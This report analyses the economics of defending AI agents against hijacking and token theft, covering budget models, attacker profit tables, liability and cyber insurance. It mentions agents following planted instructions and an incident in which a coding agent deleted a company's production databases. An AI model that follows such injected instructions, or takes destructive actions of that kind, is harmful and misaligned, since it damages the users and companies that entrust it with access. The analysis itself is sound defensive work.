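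**Tokens tied to one device or service.** A bound token works only with a private key that stays on one machine. The program proves with each request that it has the key, so a copy of the token is useless elsewhere. Binding would have stopped the AgentCorruption researchers from using an agent's credentials on their own computer. It doesn't stop a planted instruction, because the hijacked agent sends its requests from the right machine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own keys and refusing access to any agent that isn't on a central register. If several agents share a key, the company can't cut off one without cutting off all of them.

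**Fast revocation** has good evidence from real use, though from only two cases. Microsoft and Salesloft each ended a large theft by cancelling the credentials behind it. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate steps. A token may keep working after the agent stops, and a task already under way may continue after the token is cancelled. Companies also need to check that the cancellation worked. LiteLLM marked a leaked key for cancellation but never cancelled it, and Cline cancelled the wrong token.

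A vendor can encrypt each customer's tokens with a different key, so that a stolen key opens only that customer's accounts. At a hub with many customers, this slows a thief down and gives the vendor more time to notice the intrusion and revoke access before the thief recovers what it cost.

The vendor still has to notice the break-in, because an intruder who controls the program that unlocks the tokens can use it to unlock every customer's tokens in turn. Limiting how many tokens the program can unlock in an hour gives staff time to react. Vercel's intruder apparently couldn't read its protected variables, which shows that a vendor can keep some secrets safe even after a break-in. But an agent vendor can't lock its tokens away as completely, because its agents need to use them.

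## How economic models divide a security budget

A company can't afford every defence at once, and some defences make its agents less useful. Economists have several models of how much a company should spend on security, and some also help decide what it should buy first and who should pay.

### How much to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, and v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. It therefore expects to lose vL. Spending z lowers the chance of success to S(z, v), for a net benefit of

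[v − S(z, v)]·L − z.

The company should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected losses. To find that point, Gordon and Loeb needed a formula for how protection improves with spending. One of theirs is

S = v / (αz + 1)^β,

where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. Suppose a company expects to lose $100,000 a year through hijacked agents and can halve that by spending $25,000. If β is 1, another $25,000 would prevent only about $16,700 of losses, so the company should stop at $25,000.

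Under another of their formulas, S = v^(αz + 1), in their example of a potential loss of $400,000, extra security is worth buying only if between about 10% and 70% of attacks would otherwise succeed. Below that range there is little to gain, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. An agent that follows most planted instructions may be above that range, and its owner might do better to remove some of its access. Gordon and Loeb don't consider that option because they treat the size of the loss as fixed.

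With either formula, the best budget is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb left open whether this limit applies whenever spending has diminishing returns. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. The counterexample is

S = v(1 − z/b)^k,

where spending b removes the risk completely. The best budget can then come close to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if one technical condition on the curve's smoothness is relaxed. When k is only slightly above 1, the last dollars work almost as well as the first, so it pays to continue until the risk has almost gone.

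Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the 37% limit holds if each extra dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller share. Independent layers of protection meet this condition because a company can buy the best-value layer first.

An agent's exit channels behave differently. Suppose a data theft would cost a company $100,000, and the company's filters block half of all attempts to send data out through each of four channels.

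| Exits open | Expected loss | Saved by closing the latest exit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $93,750 | |
| 3 | $87,500 | $6,250 |
| 2 | $75,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 0 | $0 | $50,000 |

If closing an exit costs $15,000, a manager who judges each closure separately will never start, because the first one saves only $6,250. But closing all four costs $60,000 and saves $93,750, so the company should spend the $60,000, which is 64% of its expected loss. Large one-off costs, such as redesigning an agent, can also justify a budget above Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit, which assumes there are none. The limit is a sensible ceiling for adding filters, but it could lead a company to reject a redesign that would pay for itself.

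### Making the attack unprofitable

Gordon and Loeb also assume that the number of attacks stays the same whatever the company does. Hal Varian's economics paper *System Reliability and Free Riding* includes an attacker who can give up. Each side compares the cost of effort with what it could gain. If the defender has the better ratio, the attacker stops, and the defender needs only enough effort to keep the attacker from resuming. If the attacker has the better ratio, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacks continue.

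In the office-assistant example, a campaign against 100,000 fully connected assistants costs $6,000, succeeds 0.1% of the time and brings in $400 per success. A better filter might lower the success rate to 0.03%. Disconnecting the code repository and the payment account would lower the value of a success to $100.

| Defence | Successes | Value of each | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | $400 | $34,000 |
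| Better filter | 30 | $400 | $6,000 |
| Code and payments disconnected | 100 | $100 | $4,000 |
| Both | 30 | $100 | −$3,000 |

Either defence alone removes more than 80% of the attacker's profit, but the campaign would still be worth running. Using both makes the campaign lose money. With code and payments disconnected, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of 0.06%, so the filter could let through nearly twice as many attacks as expected before the campaign became profitable again, which leaves some margin if attackers adapt.

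The ranking of the two defenses depends on the numbers. Here, disconnecting the two systems cuts the attacker's income to 25% of its original level, while the filter cuts it to 30%. A filter that held the success rate to 0.02% would cut income further than disconnecting the systems.

An attacker who reuses an old instruction pays only $1,000 to send it, and would make a $2,000 profit even against both defences. Disconnecting everything except the mailbox would turn that profit into a $400 loss. Catching nine in ten hijackings before the attacker collects would instead turn it into a $700 loss, and the assistant could keep access to its files and customer records.

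These figures assume that every company acts. A single company that disconnects its payment account protects itself but barely changes the attacker's income. Even if every assistant had the better filter, more than two-thirds of the companies would have to disconnect code and payments before the campaign lost money. The remaining companies could keep both connected and still benefit.

Most companies also have little reason to act alone. Suppose a hijacking costs its victim $5,000, and attackers run twenty campaigns a year with a success rate of 0.1%. Each company then expects to lose $100 a year and, under the 37% limit, could justify spending only $37. The 100,000 companies together expect to lose $10 million, so a provider that protected all of them could justify spending up to $3.7 million.

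Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a defender who can spend money on finding weaknesses before an attack, on repairing them faster afterwards, or on both. The attacker then decides how hard to search for weaknesses. Depending on the costs, the defender's best choice may be to fund both, one or neither. Faster repair can be worth paying for even if it prevents no break-ins, because it leaves the attacker less time to profit from each one.

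They also calculate how long testing takes. If there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing finds any given one with probability at least ε, the chance that some attack still works after t rounds is at most

N(1 − ε)^t.

With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 225 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of having found them all. This assumes that every repair works and that later updates don't undo it. It also assumes that the list of attacks is fixed, but an agent that can read longer texts and use more tools is open to new attacks. If the list keeps growing, testing eventually finds each attack, but there may always be another that still works.

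### When safety depends on other people

Varian distinguishes systems by how people's efforts combine. If several people build one stretch of city wall, its strength may depend on their total effort. The person with the most to gain relative to the cost then does all the work, and the others rely on that person. If an enemy can climb over the lowest point, the wall's strength depends on that point, its weakest link. The person with the least reason to work hard then determines how much effort everyone makes, and nobody gains by doing more. Adding people tends to make the wall safer in the total-effort case and less safe in the weakest-link case.

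AI agents involve both layered defenses and weakest links. A malicious email has to get past the mail filter, the model and the payment system's limits, so improving any of them helps. But if ten vendors hold a company's tokens, a thief who wants its data can attack the worst protected one, and paying the other nine for better security won't stop that.

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, show how one party's neglect can discourage another from investing in security. They imagine two airlines that can screen their own passengers' bags but not bags transferred from the other airline. Screening costs $185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing $1,000 to a bomb in one of its own passengers' bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance of the same loss from a transferred bag.

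| Expected cost to one airline | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | $185 | $285 |
| Doesn't screen | $200 | $280 |

Screening is worthwhile for each airline only if the other screens too. They can therefore both end up unprotected, although they would be better off if both screened.

Computer networks are worse, because an intruder on one machine may reach all the others. If n is the number of companies and none of the others has invested, Kunreuther and Heal's model implies that protection is worth at most

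pL(1 − q)^(n − 1),

where p is the chance of a direct loss and q the chance of catching one from any given neighbour. With the airlines' figures, a company on its own should pay up to $200. With nine unprotected neighbours it should pay up to $77, and with 49 only about $1.

The fall is so steep because of the assumption that a second loss adds no damage to the first. That is reasonable for an aeroplane, but less so for a company, which can still lose money from its payment account after losing its customer list. If every loss added to the total, protection would be worth $200 whatever the neighbours did.

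### When waiting is reasonable

In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore model a defender who doesn't know which of several weaknesses is cheapest to exploit. The attacker exploits that one first, the defender repairs it, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest until none is worth attacking. They find that it can be rational for the defender to leave known weaknesses open, even when good defences are available, and repair only those that attackers use.

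Suppose a company's agents have ten weaknesses that would each cost $10,000 to fix, and only three are cheap enough for attackers to use. Fixing all ten costs $100,000. Waiting to fix each weakness until it is attacked means paying for three attacks and three repairs, which comes to $75,000 if each attack does $15,000 of damage and $150,000 if each does $40,000. Waiting is also less attractive if rushed repairs cost more or if the company already has a good idea of what attackers will do.

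This policy is reasonable for an assistant that can make small, reversible payments. It works poorly for a store of tokens, because the first attack may take everything. It also works only if the company notices the attack, and a hijacked agent's requests can look normal.

### Protecting a store of tokens

In the earlier hub example, a vendor holds tokens for 1,000 companies, and each company's tokens are worth $400 to a thief. A break-in that costs $50,000 breaks even on average if it has a 12.5% chance of success. If separate encryption keys limit each break-in to ten companies, the thief gets at most $4,000 and loses money even if the break-in is certain to succeed.

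| Case | Thief's maximum income | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customers, one key | $400,000 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 customers, one key | $4 million | 1.25% |
| Narrower tokens worth $40 each, one key | $40,000 | Never profitable |
| Separate keys, ten customers exposed | $4,000 | Never profitable |
| The same, but breaking in costs $3,000 | $4,000 | 75% |
| The same as separate keys, but a spy values one exposed customer at $1 million | About $1 million | 5% |

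Better prevention could also make the attack unprofitable, for example by lowering the chance of a break-in from 20% to 10%. But if the vendor grew to 10,000 customers, it would have to reduce that chance to below 1.25%, while separate keys would still limit a thief to $4,000. Prevention comes first when a spy wants one particular customer, because separate keys don't make that customer's data less valuable.

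An intruder who controls the vendor's own software can still unlock one group of customers after another. There are 100 groups of ten, so stealing everything is unprofitable only if unlocking each group costs the intruder at least $3,500 on average. If unlocking them costs nothing, the vendor's staff have to stop the theft before the intruder unlocks the thirteenth group.

### Who grants access and who pays

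Users grant an agent access and vendors store the credentials, but customers often bear the loss. For example, a Vercel employee granted the access and Context.ai stored the token, but the stolen keys belonged to Vercel's customers.

A vendor's own losses may be too small to justify protecting its customers. Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance each year of losing its 1,000 customers' tokens. The loss would cost each customer $5,000 and the vendor $500,000 in lost business, so the customers together expect to lose $100,000 a year and the vendor $10,000. If separate keys cost $30,000 a year and prevented most of these losses, they would save the vendor and its customers together much more than they cost, but the vendor's own share of the savings would be less than $10,000. Customers could offer to pay more for better protection, but few can check what a vendor does with their tokens.

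Making the vendor pay its customers' losses would give it a reason to buy the keys. Economists call the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider. Varian shows that when security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, charging that party for everyone's losses produces the right amount of effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents but finds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who is liable for which failure. Contracts divide losses between an agent's provider and the company using the agent, but don't cover outsiders who are harmed.

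*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding an agent's provider responsible if the agent exceeds its authorised scope or keeps acting after the user has withdrawn permission. The platform the agent connects to would be responsible for careless authentication, and providers of high-risk agents might need insurance or a bond. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that scholars increasingly agree, with a range of caveats, that AI developers rather than users are the least-cost avoiders, but it doesn't argue for that view itself. Even if that view is right, the company that trains a model may not be the vendor that stores the tokens.

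There are good arguments against making vendors pay for every loss. Customers choose many of the permissions, and they have less reason to choose narrow ones if they expect full compensation. Varian therefore prefers a negligence rule for weakest-link problems, under which a court sets a standard of care and whoever falls below it pays the others. He also warns that excessive payments could encourage people to seek injury, and that each failure might bring many claimants who all want the maximum payment.

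It may also be impossible to prove who caused a loss. Kunreuther and Heal point out that tracing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 took many months of forensic work. A company that finds criminals have its database password may have given it to several vendors, and their records may not show who leaked it. Finally, a start-up that owes 1,000 customers $5,000 each will probably go bankrupt, so most of them would get little. These objections are strongest against unlimited liability and much weaker against requiring vendors to meet a basic standard, such as cancelling a token when a user asks.

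### What insurance covers

Insurance could compensate customers when a vendor can't, but existing policies leave room for dispute. Most cyber policies assume a security event such as unauthorised access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Stealing a token clearly fits that description. But an agent that follows a planted instruction uses access its owner gave it, so coverage may depend on how the policy defines "unauthorised". Accidents are even harder to classify, such as the one discussed in Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), in which a coding agent deleted a software company's production databases in April.

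Insurers have been slow to say publicly which policies cover which AI losses. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AXA XL described four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and a payment fraud that uses a faked voice or video, but didn't specify which policy would pay for each. CyberCube, which analyses risk for insurers, drew up a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven kinds of policy, but left all 66 squares blank for insurers to fill in, according to *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026).

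Reports also differ on where the market is heading. Claims Journal reported in August that insurers were mostly clarifying their policies rather than excluding AI. The insurer QBE said that its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, said in November that insurers were excluding AI faster than they were adding it. Neither account gives a count of policies, so a company has to read its own policy to find out what it covers.

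Insurers have good reason to worry about hubs, because one failure can cause losses at many clients at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of AI models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that each have a 2% chance of losing $5,000 in a year. If their risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, or $100,000. If they all depend on one vendor and suffer losses together, it will pay nothing in most years and $5 million in a bad one. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

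Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at a model provider until insurers can estimate those losses better. This would protect insurers but leave customers without cover for losses they can do little to prevent. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to base prices partly on tests of agents, because claims records go out of date too quickly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has an interest in such testing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of ElevenLabs, which launched an insured voice agent in February after AIUC had certified it using simulated attacks.

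Unconditional insurance could make agents less safe. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of moral hazard (insured people taking less care) unless liability depends on checks such as whether an agent's limits work. Kunreuther and Heal argue that separate insurers have little reason to reward a company for protecting its neighbours. A single insurer covering a vendor and all its customers would save money whenever the vendor protected its tokens better, so it could offer the vendor a discount large enough to pay for separate keys.
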